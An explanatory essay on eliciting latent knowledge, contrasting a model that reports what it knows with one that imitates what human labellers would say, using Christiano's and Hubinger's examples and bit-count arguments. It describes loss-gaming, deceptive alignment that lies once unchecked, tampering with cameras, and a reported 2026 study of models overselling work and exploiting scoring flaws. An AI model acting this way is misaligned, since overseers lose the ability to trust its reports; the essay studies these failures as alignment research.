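# Whether a model trained on human answers learns to answer questions or to imitate people

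## Two policies that fit the same training answers

Developers teach a machine-learning model to answer questions by showing it questions with answers that people have written or approved, and adjusting the model until its own answers match. The model might learn to work out what is true and report it, or it might learn to work out what a person would say and say that. The results look the same as long as the people who supplied the answers were right. They differ where people are mistaken, have been deceived, or face a question that is too hard for them.

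AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, usually discuss this problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". The aim is to get a model to report the information it has, including information that nobody can check.

### The naive training strategy

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described a simple version of the problem in 2021. Suppose a developer trains one model both to carry out a task that requires a good understanding of the world, such as making money, and to answer a wide range of questions about what is going on. To teach it to answer questions, the developer picks ones that people can answer reliably and trains the model on their answers. The developer then asks the model the questions that people can't answer reliably.

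Christiano called this the naive training strategy. He hoped the model would answer questions using the same knowledge it uses to do its task. If it buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. If it predicts the merger because it has inferred that executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks. He wanted the model to share its knowledge of the world, not to justify its decisions.

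Another of his examples shows how this can go wrong. A model receives video of the last few days in the life of a woman named Alice and answers questions about what will happen next. To make the training data, the developers cut a recording and give the model only the part before the cut. People then answer questions about the period after it, such as whether Alice took the train home. Each training example consists of a video, a question and an answer.

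Now suppose the model has become good enough at prediction to foresee that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. Suppose also, for illustration, that the threat will arrive as a message on her phone that no camera can read, that she will tell nobody, and that in the afternoon she will send the blackmailer money labeled "rent". The developers ask the model whether anyone is going to threaten Alice.

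A policy is a rule for turning inputs into answers. One possible policy, the question-answerer, answers from the model's prediction of what will happen tomorrow. That prediction includes a man sending Alice a threatening message to demand money, so the answer is yes. Another possible policy, the human imitator, uses the same prediction to work out what a person would write after watching tomorrow's footage. That person would see Alice glance at her phone, go to work and pay her rent, so the answer is no.

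Both policies correctly answer whether Alice will take the train home, and both predict that she will make the payment. When asked why she will pay, the question-answerer mentions the blackmail, while the human imitator mentions the rent. If the blackmailer were going to shout his demands in front of a camera, both policies would report the threat, because a person watching would have noticed it. The human imitator is wrong only about facts that the people writing the answers would have missed, so it is hard to catch with questions those people can grade.

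### What the two policies share

To predict the blackmail, the network must contain a world model, a part that represents what is happening and predicts what will happen. Alice and the people who write the training answers are part of the world, so a good enough world model includes a human model, which predicts what people believe, say and do. Neither model has to represent things in anything like English. The network may represent the blackmail as a pattern of numbers spread over many units, and group it with other patterns in ways that match no human word. Describing the blackmail in a sentence therefore requires a translation, which is a mapping between the model's internal concepts and natural language.

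A network can answer questions with a separate head, a final part that turns shared internal computation into one kind of output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses this setup, with one head that predicts the coming video and another that answers questions about it. The question-answering head, called the reporter, shares with the video predictor all the computation used to work out what is going on. The two policies are two ways the reporter might learn to use that computation.

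Evan Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, wrote this out as a pair of short programs. Let x be the input (here, the video) and q the question. Both programs start by running the world model on x, which yields a set of basic statements about the situation, and both then deduce further statements from those. Only the last step differs:

- The question-answerer applies a function f₊, which turns q into a statement in the model's internal language, looks for its answer among the deduced statements, and turns that answer back into natural language.
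- The human imitator applies a function f₋, which looks among the deduced statements for one of the form "asked q about x, the human answers a", and outputs a.

The second function, f₋, passes q as a string of characters to the person simulated in the world model, who interprets the question, so f₋ doesn't have to. In the running example, f₊ needs some way of recognising blackmail in the network's internal representations, while f₋ only needs the world model to predict how a viewer of the footage would respond to the word "blackmail".

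Real networks are surely messier than these simplified pictures. Christiano and colleagues expect them to mix heuristics, correlations and several kinds of reasoning. They use the simplified pictures anyway because they think a training method that fails in a simple and possible case shouldn't be relied on.

### Why the training answers do not decide between them

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's answers fall from the training answers. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. If every training answer is correct and the model knows enough to give it, the question-answerer and the human imitator behave identically on the training set, so they have the same loss, which gives no reason to prefer either. They differ only in how they generalise to inputs unlike those in training.

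One reason for hope was that the network has to develop an understanding of the situation to predict it, and reporting that understanding directly looks like a natural way to answer questions. In 2021, after years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large share of those optimistic about alignment were counting on something like this, expecting sufficiently capable models to generalise to honest reporting. He added that many alignment researchers thought the whole project hopeless. He disagreed with the sceptics about method, because he wanted to find the simplest case in which the strategy fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

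In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The model may have learned to predict whether code is correct or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the training data fit both policies. The two policies would give opposite labels to code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

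They also prove that a training method may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of one that reports its own beliefs. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and that the method does not favour any one of the models that perform optimally in training. This result is less alarming than the paper's title, because it attaches no probability to "may" and depends mainly on the second assumption. Actual training methods tend to find some models more readily than others that fit the data equally well. The theorem therefore does not settle which of the two kinds of model training favours in practice.

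The usual tool for reasoning about this is the simplicity prior, the assumption that training favours models that take fewer bits to specify. A bit is a single binary digit. If a model takes k bits to write down, the prior gives it a probability of 2^(−k). One bit more halves the prior probability, and ten bits more divide it by 1,024. When two models fit the data perfectly, the data drop out of the comparison and only the description lengths remain:

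P(question-answerer | data) / P(human imitator | data) = 2^(L_imitator − L_answerer)

Here each L is the length of a model in bits. Both models contain the same world model, so its length also cancels, however large it is. This leaves the difference between the bits needed to specify f₊ and the bits needed to specify f₋ once the world model is in place. Small differences here matter a great deal, and Christiano illustrated the worry with invented figures in which the imitator is shorter by thousands of bits.

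The simplicity prior is a stand-in for whatever prior training actually has. Hubinger claims only that machine learning does "something like" picking the most probable model under some implicit prior, and gradient descent does not explicitly measure the length of programs. Arguments from bit counts are therefore best read as arguments about which policy requires more new machinery, not as forecasts of what a particular training run will produce.

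### Where the problem came from, and what people call it

Christiano came to the naive strategy from a slightly different starting point. In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), he imagined a model that is excellent at predicting what Alice will say next. Developers can check its predictions against what she says. The model may use a detailed representation of her thoughts to predict her words and still have no way of answering the question "What is Alice thinking?"

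He called knowledge of this kind inaccessible. By his definition, information is accessible if people can check it themselves, given other accessible information, or if the simplest model that supplies some accessible information happens to supply it too. Everything else is inaccessible. For example, what a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money the account holder really has may not be.

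The human imitator already appears in that essay, as a special case of a policy that Christiano labelled BAD. BAD responds to each question with the answer it predicts would make the person doing the training happiest. A model that can predict people can do this without any new mechanism for explaining Alice's thoughts.

Several blog posts followed in 2021. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano asked whether models that learn to answer honestly where people can check will stay honest where they cannot, and urged others to run experiments. Hubinger's programs came out of his work with Christiano. Christiano's report with Cotra and Xu appeared in December 2021 and replaced the example of Alice with a vault whose camera can keep showing a diamond after thieves have taken it. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*,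 identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Nearly all of these works use their own terms. Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) even has separate names for its mathematical versions of the two policies.

| Work | Question-answerer | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's other posts of 2021 | intended policy, intended model | instrumental policy, instrumental model |
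| *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* | IntendedAnswer | HumanAnswer |
| Hubinger | honest embedding | mimicry embedding |
| Christiano and colleagues | direct translator | human simulator |
| Friedl and colleagues | honest agent | evaluation simulator |

The terms in a column are not perfect synonyms. "Instrumental policy" is the loosest of them. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano uses it for any policy that games the loss function, including one that predicts what a human would say. The distinction matters if developers stop asking people to write answers and ask them to grade the model's answers instead. A policy that gives whatever answer will get the best grade is no longer copying what a person would have written, but it will still deny the blackmail if the graders would mark a denial as correct. "Loss-gaming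 policy" is a clearer name for this wider class, and the human imitator is the member of it that fits training on human-written answers. The evaluation simulator of Friedl and colleagues is also broader than the human imitator, since the evaluator it simulates need not be a person.

### Why it matters which one a model learns

If people could check every answer, a human imitator would be harmless and often useful. But people most need a model's answers to questions where they cannot check them. The naive strategy has to leave those questions out of training, because people would often get them wrong and the model would learn to repeat their mistakes.

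The damage grows when developers act on the answers. Suppose they use the model to compare plans for keeping Alice safe, and choose a plan after which it reports no threat. A question-answerer would lead them to plans under which nobody threatens her, but a human imitator would lead them to plans under which nobody watching the footage would notice a threat. They could then choose a plan that makes a blackmailer more discreet as easily as one that stops him. Christiano and colleagues similarly conclude that if the reporter in their vault example turns out to be a human simulator, the system again has an incentive to tamper with its own cameras.

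Christiano's posts describe three pressures that could tip training towards imitation. First, a network that already predicts people can reuse those parameters to produce answers, whereas the question-answerer may need a translation built specially. Second, some training answers are wrong in ways the model could have predicted from its knowledge of people. Only the human imitator matches these answers, so the loss starts to favour imitation. Third, the easiest method for a network may be to predict what the cameras will show and then infer what happened, as a person would. According to *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, this could favour human-like mistakes even if nothing else pushed the network to predict people.

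## What separates answering, imitating and deceiving

To find out whether any of these pressures has produced a human imitator, developers need cases where an imitator would behave differently from a question-answerer. These are the cases where the model has relevant information that the person answering lacks, and behaviour in them defines the difference between the two.

### What counts as knowing better

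A lot depends on the word "knows", and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of it. They look instead for cases so clear that nobody would argue about them. To claim that a model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, they want to show three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
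- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete in the world, and that the case is a typical one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

Alice's blackmail meets all three conditions. The model can predict what people say about blackmail in general, a message demanding money under threat is a typical example, and the model predicts the "rent" payment because it predicts the threat. Christiano and colleagues also offer a more technical sign that a model knows a fact, which is that some feature of the network's computation tracks the fact and this improves the model's predictions.

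Many wrong answers do not show whether a model is answering questions or imitating people. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano imagines a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is out of view. If the model has not detected the chair either, answering and imitating give the same wrong number. They give different numbers only if the model has detected it. A model that answers questions can therefore still be wrong, because it reports its beliefs, which may be false.

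Simply defining the relevant cases as the ones where the two policies disagree leads to a problem that Hubinger met in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He needed a rule for picking out the questions that a simulated person is competent to answer. Checking whether the person does understand a question amounts to checking whether the two policies agree, so a rule based on that would be circular. He wanted a rule for whether the person *should* understand it, but he had no satisfactory one.

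### Four cases

Christiano and colleagues describe the question-answerer as reporting what a person should believe about the situation, and the human imitator as reporting what a person would believe after seeing the evidence available to them. The table applies this distinction to four kinds of case.

| Case | What the model knows | Question | Question-answerer | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
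| Tampered camera | Thieves have taken the diamond, and the camera shows false footage | Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Manipulated labeller | The blackmailer has convinced the person writing the answers that he is Alice's landlord | Is Alice paying her landlord? | No | Yes |
| Question beyond human knowledge | Some harmless-looking commands will corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that no human understands | Will these commands interfere with the camera? | Yes | No |
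| Respondent with known false beliefs | The respondent blames a rival group for every social problem | What causes our problems? | The causes in the model's own picture of the world | The rival group |

A second camera might expose the theft of the diamond, and a different labeller might see through the blackmailer, but nobody the developers could hire would answer the transistor question correctly.

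The last row adapts an example from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers. A person asks a language model for an important superintelligent insight. The model predicts which answer the person is most likely to believe and blames everything on their outgroup, which delights them. The imitator's answer depends on who is asking or answering, even though the facts are the same for everyone.

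This suggests two comparisons. Changing what the person believes while holding the facts fixed changes a human imitator's answer but not a question-answerer's, and changing the facts while holding the person's beliefs fixed does the reverse. For example, if Alice's payment really were rent and the footage looked the same, the question-answerer would switch from reporting a threat to reporting none, while the imitator would report none both times. Honesty tests and studies of network internals can both use these comparisons.

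### Predicting better people

Imitators vary a good deal in quality, because a model can predict better answerers than the average labeller. One possibility is to predict a perfectly careful person. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* defines this ideal with a formula. Let ω be what the person observes, s a possible course of events, and O(s) what the person would observe if s happened. The answer to a question q is then

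HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The person works out how probable each course of events is given the observations, and answers from those probabilities. Asked whether there is a cat in the room, the person might reply that there was one until recently but it has probably just left. Real people only approximate this. The ideal person makes no reasoning errors, but still understands the world as a human does and has only the evidence in the observations.

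Christiano and colleagues give an example of how much a viewer's care can improve a model's answers. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and someone breaks in through number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A model that predicts this viewer will give the same answer. A model that predicts a viewer who checks all hundred will report the break-in. Neither model will report the transistor attack, because a viewer who doesn't know the relevant physics won't learn it by being more careful.

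A model could also predict the answers that the developers' best labelling process would produce. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano distinguishes a simple process, in which one person answers, from a complex one. In the complex process, developers collect camera footage, answers from many people and traces from computer programs, and use machine-learning systems to help them before settling on an answer. If the evidence included the message on Alice's phone, a model that predicts this process would report the blackmail.

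Christiano and colleagues extend the idea to people who use AI assistants to do new science. A model that predicts those people's conclusions would also report the transistor attack if their research had uncovered the effect. It would be wrong only about what the research had missed, but they suspect that could be a lot. Training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less than training one that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

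An imitator agrees with the question-answerer on more questions as the person or process it predicts improves. Which questions the best of these imitators would get wrong matters more than whether they should still be called "human imitators". If a model knows little that its labelling process could not find out, the remaining difference may be too small to worry about. The difference grows when a model learns things from data that people cannot interpret.

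### Human wording

A policy that answers correctly in a person's words is a question-answerer, though it may look like another partial imitator. A commenter on Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) pointed out that when answers are text, many strings are correct, and the model has to pick the one that the human would use. To do that, it needs a fairly good understanding of how the person thinks.

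A policy can take its facts from the world model and use the human model only for phrasing. It would report that someone will threaten Alice, and it might write "extortion" if the labellers preferred that word. Its answer would still change with the facts, so the policy counts as a question-answerer by the test above.

The comment does identify a problem with the training method. If developers train a model to match human answers word for word, a question-answerer that words things its own way has a higher loss than an imitator, even when everything it reports is true. Christiano agreed that this needs something clever. He suggested learning to recognise when one answer is unambiguously worse than another, instead of imitating people's answers, and correcting the model only when it gives an unambiguously worse one. This would not penalise "extortion". He said he still saw many problems with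 the idea and did not know whether the problem could be solved.

### Whether there is a "real" answer

Some readers doubted the distinction between answering questions and imitating people. A commenter on *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* objected that Christiano had given no way to tell "real" answers from "fake" ones. The commenter thought there were no real answers, only answers that are more or less useful for some purpose, and argued that any "real" answer is ultimately a human one because people set up the whole system. On this view, the two policies differ only in whether they imitate people directly or indirectly.

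Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but said people can agree that it differs from imitation because everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated. In his example, a model reports that no one entered a data centre after someone has entered, taken control of the drives holding the surveillance logs, and altered the logs to remove every trace. He considers that answer wrong, and when such an answer plays a critical part in a story about a catastrophe, he wants to find out what caused it and look for a training method that avoids producing it.

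For Christiano, the only fundamental things in this research are training algorithms, which people can run, and predictions about the harm those algorithms could cause. He uses ideas such as a "wrong answer" as rough guides for finding these predictions, so he does not need a theory of truth.

The commenter replied with a variation. Suppose an authorised employee entered the data centre, and the question came up during an investigation of a security breach. "No one entered" might then be a reasonable reply, since everyone involved understands it to mean that no unauthorised person did.

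This point about language is fair, but the original objection still fails. The purpose of the conversation determines which question people are asking. Once it is clear that they are asking about intruders, the answer depends on whether there was one, and the commenter accepted that denying a real intruder would be obviously wrong. An imitator would still deny that there was an intruder if the altered logs would have fooled the labellers.

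Christiano and colleagues deal with vagueness by looking only for failures on straightforward questions and leaving borderline cases alone. In one of their examples, a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone has replaced it piece by piece in that minute, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair. But it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it, when the actual reason is that someone chose matching parts.

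Christiano and colleagues care most about distinctions such as whether people in some future look safe because they are safe or because somebody has worked hard to make it look that way. A model can make this distinction without settling borderline questions such as what counts as the same chair. This focus on clear failures leaves some questions with no clear right answer. Suppose people believe that bad air called miasma causes influenza, and they ask a model that knows about viruses whether miasma was present at a party. Christiano and colleagues would not treat either reply as a compelling failure, and they regard the right behaviour there as a problem for philosophy.

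### Questions with many honest answers

Open questions raise a different problem. Another commenter on *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gave the example "Is this good art?" Predicting the answer requires knowing something about the person who gives it, so a correct model has to include the respondent.

In an exchange with Hubinger and Christiano, a reader generalized the point. The facts settle how many chairs are in a room, but "How should I go about designing a chair?" has an enormous number of honest answers, and choosing a good one requires some idea of what the asker knows and values. The reader divided answering into deciding what is true and deciding which truth to state. Training on closed questions, where the question makes clear what kind of answer is wanted, teaches a model only how to decide what is true. The reader suspected that a model that could also choose well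 among true statements would be doing something very close to predicting the human.

Christiano replied by again proposing to relax the training. He suggested that developers ask whether one answer is much more wrong than another, and train the model to avoid definitely wrong answers. He thought questions of usefulness could mostly come later. Once a model reliably reports its beliefs on closed questions, people could debate which answer to an open question is best, using those reports as evidence. He expected plenty of problems of this kind, but he thought other problems were more likely to make the whole approach fail and wanted to understand those first.

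The reader was not satisfied, because a debate needs a judge, and a model trained to judge debates might judge honestly or might predict how a human would judge.

Hubinger was more hopeful. He imagined training a model only on closed questions, with a method that favours the question-answerer, and then using it on open questions. He expected it to generalise to these if the initial training went right. He thinks the hard part is being confident that the model has learned to answer questions honestly rather than to predict people.

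The reader's objection shows that a question-answerer needs a human model to be useful, but not that it has to use that model to decide what is true. Suppose the developers ask what they should know about Alice's day tomorrow. A policy could use its human model to work out that the developers care more about threats than about lunch, and then use its world model to report the blackmail.

A policy that picks the most welcome true statement can also hide things. It could reply that Alice will go to work as usual and send a payment in the afternoon, which is true but conceals the blackmail as well as a lie would. A closed follow-up question, such as whether anyone is going to threaten her, would expose the omission if the model answers closed questions from its world model. This is a good reason to work on closed questions first, as Christiano proposed. He hoped a model would report the blackmail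 when asked, or at least hold a conversation from which people could reasonably judge whether it was happening, but he did not require the model to volunteer it.

### Imitation without a hidden aim

A human imitator tells the developers that nobody will threaten Alice even though its world model contains the threat. This looks like lying and is easy to confuse with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other aims later.

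Imitation and deception produce different patterns of error. A deceptively aligned model that wants control of the developers' money would answer accurately during training, because it expects the developers to change it otherwise. Afterwards it would give whatever answers help it get the money. It might report the blackmail truthfully to win trust, even though no person watching the footage would have noticed it. It might also lie about something anyone could see on the footage, once it expects nobody to look.

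A model that imitates people would make mistakes where people lack knowledge, and it would make the same mistakes whether or not anyone was checking. Experimenters should therefore test for imitation by varying what the labellers know, and for deceptive alignment by varying whether the model has reason to expect a check or has something to gain by lying.

The wider class of policies that game the loss comes closer to deceptive alignment, and Christiano discusses the relation in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He often has in mind models that are "intrinsically motivated" to game the loss. Such a model gives high-scoring answers because training shaped it to, and it has no further plan to gain influence. The idea therefore makes sense without a theory of goals or goal-directed agents.

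Christiano and colleagues similarly describe the human imitator as short-sighted. It treats each input separately and gives the answer a human would find most convincing, without trying to keep its stories consistent across inputs. A deceptive model would have to keep its stories consistent to retain the developers' trust. But in both problems, an honest policy competes with another policy that has the same training loss, and Christiano and colleagues believe that a technique for favouring the honest policy over the imitator would probably also help against deceptive alignment.

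In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano guessed that simple forms of loss-gaming, such as telling people what they want to hear, would appear much earlier than deceptive alignment. A model can learn to do this without planning far ahead or understanding how training works. He expected more ordinary failures of generalisation to appear even earlier, and in 2021 he did not think loss-gaming would be a problem for existing systems such as GPT-3.

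Imitation could arise earlier because it needs fewer abilities, but this does not mean that training will favour it once it is possible. This argument about prerequisites also weakens as models improve. A model that can plan over long periods and knows how its developers train it can adopt either kind of policy, so the order in which they first became possible matters little.

### Whether false statements come from an intention to deceive

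If Christiano was right about the order, models should go through a period of saying things they know are false without being generally disposed to deceive. Two researchers argued in 2026 that the frontier models of the time were roughly in that state. The models oversold their work, claimed too early to have finished tasks, and exploited flaws in how developers scored them. When someone pointed this out, they seemed embarrassed, and then they did it again. A person in the same position would be more likely to get defensive or cover it up.

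The researchers then tested whether training on false answers would make a model more generally dishonest. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized language model, 400 blog posts whose authors' gender was on record, and told it to reason about each author's gender and commit to an answer. It answered wrongly 29% of the time. They built two pairs of training sets from its output. In the first pair, one set contained the transcripts with correct answers and the other contained those with wrong answers. In the second pair, both sets contained the 284 correct transcripts, but one set had the final answers reversed and the reasoning unchanged.

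After training, the researchers tested the models for dishonesty on an unrelated subject, using 90 questions on topics that the Chinese state censors. They measured how often each model evaded the question and how far it adopted the government's framing. The models trained on false answers scored the same on both measures as those trained on true ones. All four adopted the government's framing less than the original model had, by about 14 percentage points, so training had changed them, but the falsity of the answers made no difference. The researchers got the same result with a second model, Gemma 3 27B.

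In this test, a model can give a wrong answer by mistake, and training on that answer would teach it to make errors rather than to lie. The researchers therefore built a stricter version, in which they sampled 16 answers for each post and kept those that were persuasive but false. On the 34 responses they selected, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity) recovered the author's true gender 74% of the time. Training on these answers made the model adopt the official framing somewhat more, but it had no effect on a separate test that puts models under pressure to lie. Telling the model to play a deceiver during training had no consistent effect either.

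The stricter version is suggestive, but it covers only 34 responses. The probe succeeded on 74% of them, or about 25, where guessing would get about 17. For at least nine responses, there is no sign that the model contained the truth it was supposedly contradicting. The researchers also tested only one kind of hidden knowledge, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for keeping a secret over time. They suggest that general deception might require a stable role or repeated success at concealment.

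There is also contrary evidence from 2025, when researchers described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to a much broader tendency to scheme. The findings could be reconciled if this spread depends on whether the model represents the behaviour it is learning as deceitful. It may represent a wrong guess about a blogger as only a mistake.

These results fit the early part of Christiano's expected order, since they show false statements without much sign of a general intention to deceive. They provide little evidence about when imitation appears, because the wrong answers came from the model itself and nobody checked whether it was predicting what people would say. They are relevant to detecting imitators, since a monitor that searches for an intention to deceive could miss a human imitator that denies the blackmail. That policy need not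 represent its denial as a lie.

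## How reusing the human model favours imitation

Reusing the human model could favour imitation even if every training answer were correct. A network that can predict what will happen to Alice already has parameters that predict people. Training must then add a head that produces answers, and how much it must add depends on whether the model learns to answer questions or to imitate people.

The human imitator's head can be very simple, because it only has to locate the network's representation of what a labeller will write in reply to a question and output it.

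The question-answerer needs a translation that covers blackmail, trains, rent and anything else the developers may ask about. Much of this is detail that no general rule could replace. For example, English speakers draw the line between a threat and a warning in a particular place, and the translation has to contain that fact in some form.

Christiano attributed the extra complexity to redundancy. A model that predicts people in enough detail already contains information about how they use words. A network with a question-answering head therefore stores this information twice, once in its model of people and again in the translation. A network that imitates people stores it only once, because the simulated people interpret the questions.

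### Counting the bits

Christiano's invented figures put the world model at a trillion bits, the imitating head at 1,000 and the answering head at 10,000. The imitator then takes 1,000,000,001,000 bits in all, and the question-answerer takes 1,000,000,010,000. Under the simplicity prior, the odds are therefore:

P(human imitator | data) / P(question-answerer | data) = 2^(10,000 − 1,000) = 2^9,000

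Written out, this number has 2,710 digits, even though the difference in length is only about nine billionths of either model.

These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ten thousand bits is 1,250 bytes, or about half a page of text, which could hardly contain the meaning of a natural language. A realistic translation would be much longer, and the imitator's advantage would grow with it unless the imitating head became longer too.

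One reader took the missing 9,000 bits to mean that truthful people are 2^9,000 times rarer than untruthful ones in the world model. Christiano replied that the length of a head does not depend on how often people tell the truth. In his example, a fraction 2^(−10,000) of all possible functions answer questions correctly, while a fraction 2^(−1,000) look up what the person says. A truthful person can also be mistaken, and then looking up her answer does not reveal what the model represents as true.

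### Whether the translation can reuse the human model too

If the trouble is that the network stores language twice, the translation might avoid the cost by borrowing from the human model. Hubinger's notation helps to show how much it would have to borrow. His two programs share a world model, W, and differ only in the last step, where f₊ translates and f₋ looks up what the person would say. Write C(f | W) for the number of bits needed to specify a function f when W is already available. The lengths of the programs are then

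C(M₊) = C(W) + C(f₊ | W)

C(M₋) = C(W) + C(f₋ | W)

The programs also share the deduction step, which adds the same small amount to both and so doesn't affect the comparison. The imitator has no advantage if C(f₊ | W) is no larger than C(f₋ | W). Hubinger supposes that f₊ is longer than f₋ when written from scratch, but it remains an open question how much shorter f₊ becomes once W is available.

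His answer in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* was "Maybe", and he thought it very plausible that f₊ shrinks enough. A world model that includes people should contain a lot of information about natural language, which f₊ could use as well as f₋ can.

With Christiano's figures, the translation must recover 9,000 of its 10,000 bits to make the question-answerer as likely as the imitator, and developers would then still need some further reason for training to pick the question-answerer. If it recovered 8,000, the answering head would still take 2,000 bits, against 1,000 for imitation, and the odds would favour imitation by 2^1,000.

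Hubinger gave two cases in which the saving falls short. In one, the human model works at the level of neurons. Such a model would predict every word that Alice says, but no part of it would stand for the meaning of "blackmail", and f₊ could not easily work that meaning out from billions of simulated cells. The imitator would only have to locate one kind of event, the person writing an answer.

This case shows that a network can contain information that takes a lot of computation to use. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and Hubinger notes in passing that such functions can complicate the count of shared bits. A short program might in principle recover the translation by running the simulated person through huge numbers of situations and working out what her words refer to, but it would be far too slow to use inside a question-answering head. Christiano also doubted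 that there was a more efficient way to write the translation without copying people's errors along with their vocabulary.

In Hubinger's other case, the human model represents people at a higher level, with a procedure for reasoning in natural language that f₊ could reuse. This procedure can only predict real people if it includes their biases and mistakes. The simplest way to reuse it is to copy all of it, in which case f₊ gives the same wrong answers as f₋.

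People tend to call a regular payment "rent" when it has that label. A human model has to include this habit, since it predicts what people will say about Alice's bank statement. A translation that copied the habit would call the blackmail money rent. To avoid this, the translation must separate what "rent" means from the shortcuts people use to recognise it, and the instructions for doing so take extra bits. The training answers don't help, because the shortcut led to the right answer in all of them.

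The neuron case seems unlikely, because a network that learns from video or text has almost no data about neurons, and simulating them would take far more computation than predicting people from their habits and beliefs. Copied mistakes are a more serious worry, because any network that predicts people well has to learn their mistakes. Hubinger did not estimate how likely either case was, but he treated the problem as real for the rest of his analysis because he had found plausible assumptions under which it would arise.

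### When the network has no human model to reuse

The count changes if the world model contains no human model. Christiano and colleagues considered this case in their vault example, where the reporter uses the internal state of a network that predicts video. To imitate a viewer, the reporter has to contain the viewer's whole picture of the world, a method for drawing conclusions from it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. A reporter that translates the predictor's state only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's terms. It can leave out how those concepts affect one another, because the predictor has already computed what happened.

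Some translations are short. A person may think of the diamond's location as one of a few options, such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor may instead record what is at each point in space. The translation then searches the points for the diamond and checks which option matches its location.

Other translations get longer as the network's concepts move away from human ones. Suppose the developers ask how many people are in the room. If the network represents solid objects, the translation needs a rule for which objects are people. If it represents molecules, the translation must also specify how molecules make up objects, and atoms or physical fields require further layers. The complexity of imitating a viewer stays fixed because it depends on the viewer's picture of the world. Imitation therefore becomes the simpler policy for a large enough predictor,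 even if the reporter has to answer only one kind of question.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic. It also can't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have a similar effect. In 2021, they thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for existing networks.

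The table shows how much depends on what the network already contains. It uses Christiano's figures for the two heads and assumes, for illustration, that a human model takes a million bits to specify.

| What the world model contains | Bits the imitator adds | Bits the question-answerer adds | Effect of the simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human model that is no help with translation | 1,000 | 10,000 | Favours imitation by 2^9,000 |
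| A human model that saves 8,000 bits of translation | 1,000 | 2,000 | Favours imitation by 2^1,000 |
| A human model that saves 9,000 bits of translation | 1,000 | 1,000 | Favours neither |
| No human model | 1,001,000 | 10,000 | Favours answering by 2^991,000 |

Whether a network has a human model depends on its other task. A model that trades stocks must predict how investors and executives will behave, so a human model is useful. A human model doesn't help predict the shapes of proteins, so an imitating head on a network trained for that task would have to learn about people from the training answers alone. Many systems fall between these cases. For example, a network that guards a vault may represent thieves in detail but nothing about how someone in an office interprets the footage. The imitator could reuse what the network represents about people in general, but it would still have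 to learn how that person interprets the footage.

Reusing computation can also help the question-answerer. By the time the predictor has produced its video, it has already computed that thieves took the diamond, and a translating head may be able to reuse that result. An imitating head still has to compute what a viewer would conclude from the footage. Christiano and colleagues thought this benefit might grow with the size of the predictor. In Hubinger's programs the benefit disappears, because the shared deduction procedure also derives the person's reply. A network trained on video differs from these programs because its training rewards computing what a viewer would say only if the viewer's words affect what the camera shows.

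### Whether gradient descent behaves like a simplicity prior

All these counts assume that training favours models with short descriptions. One reader objected that "spending bits" makes sense for a search that draws whole models at random and rejects those that don't fit, but not for gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps. Christiano was not committed to the simplicity prior either. He claimed to know only that the prior, whatever it was, had allowed the model to learn something people did not understand.

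He connected bits to gradient descent by treating the distance that training moves the parameters as a cost. Let θ₀ be the parameters at the start of training and θ the parameters at the end. The prior probability of ending at θ is then proportional to

exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes and σ sets how steeply the probability falls. A parameter that stays where it was costs nothing, so a head that can use existing machinery unchanged is cheap.

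This measure can give a different ranking from counting bits. Suppose a translation requires changing each of 10,000 parameters by 0.01, while an imitating head requires changing each of ten parameters by 1. The squared changes add up to 1 for the translation and 10 for the imitating head, so the prior above favours the question-answerer. If the prior used the sum of the absolute changes instead, the totals would be 100 for the translation and 10 for the imitating head, and it would favour imitation.

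Hubinger noticed this sensitivity when he examined a proposed remedy. Squared distance penalises a computation less when it is spread over many parameters, whereas absolute distance does not. He found it very unclear whether a neural network's implicit prior resembles squared distance, and he did not think absolute distance was a good model of it either.

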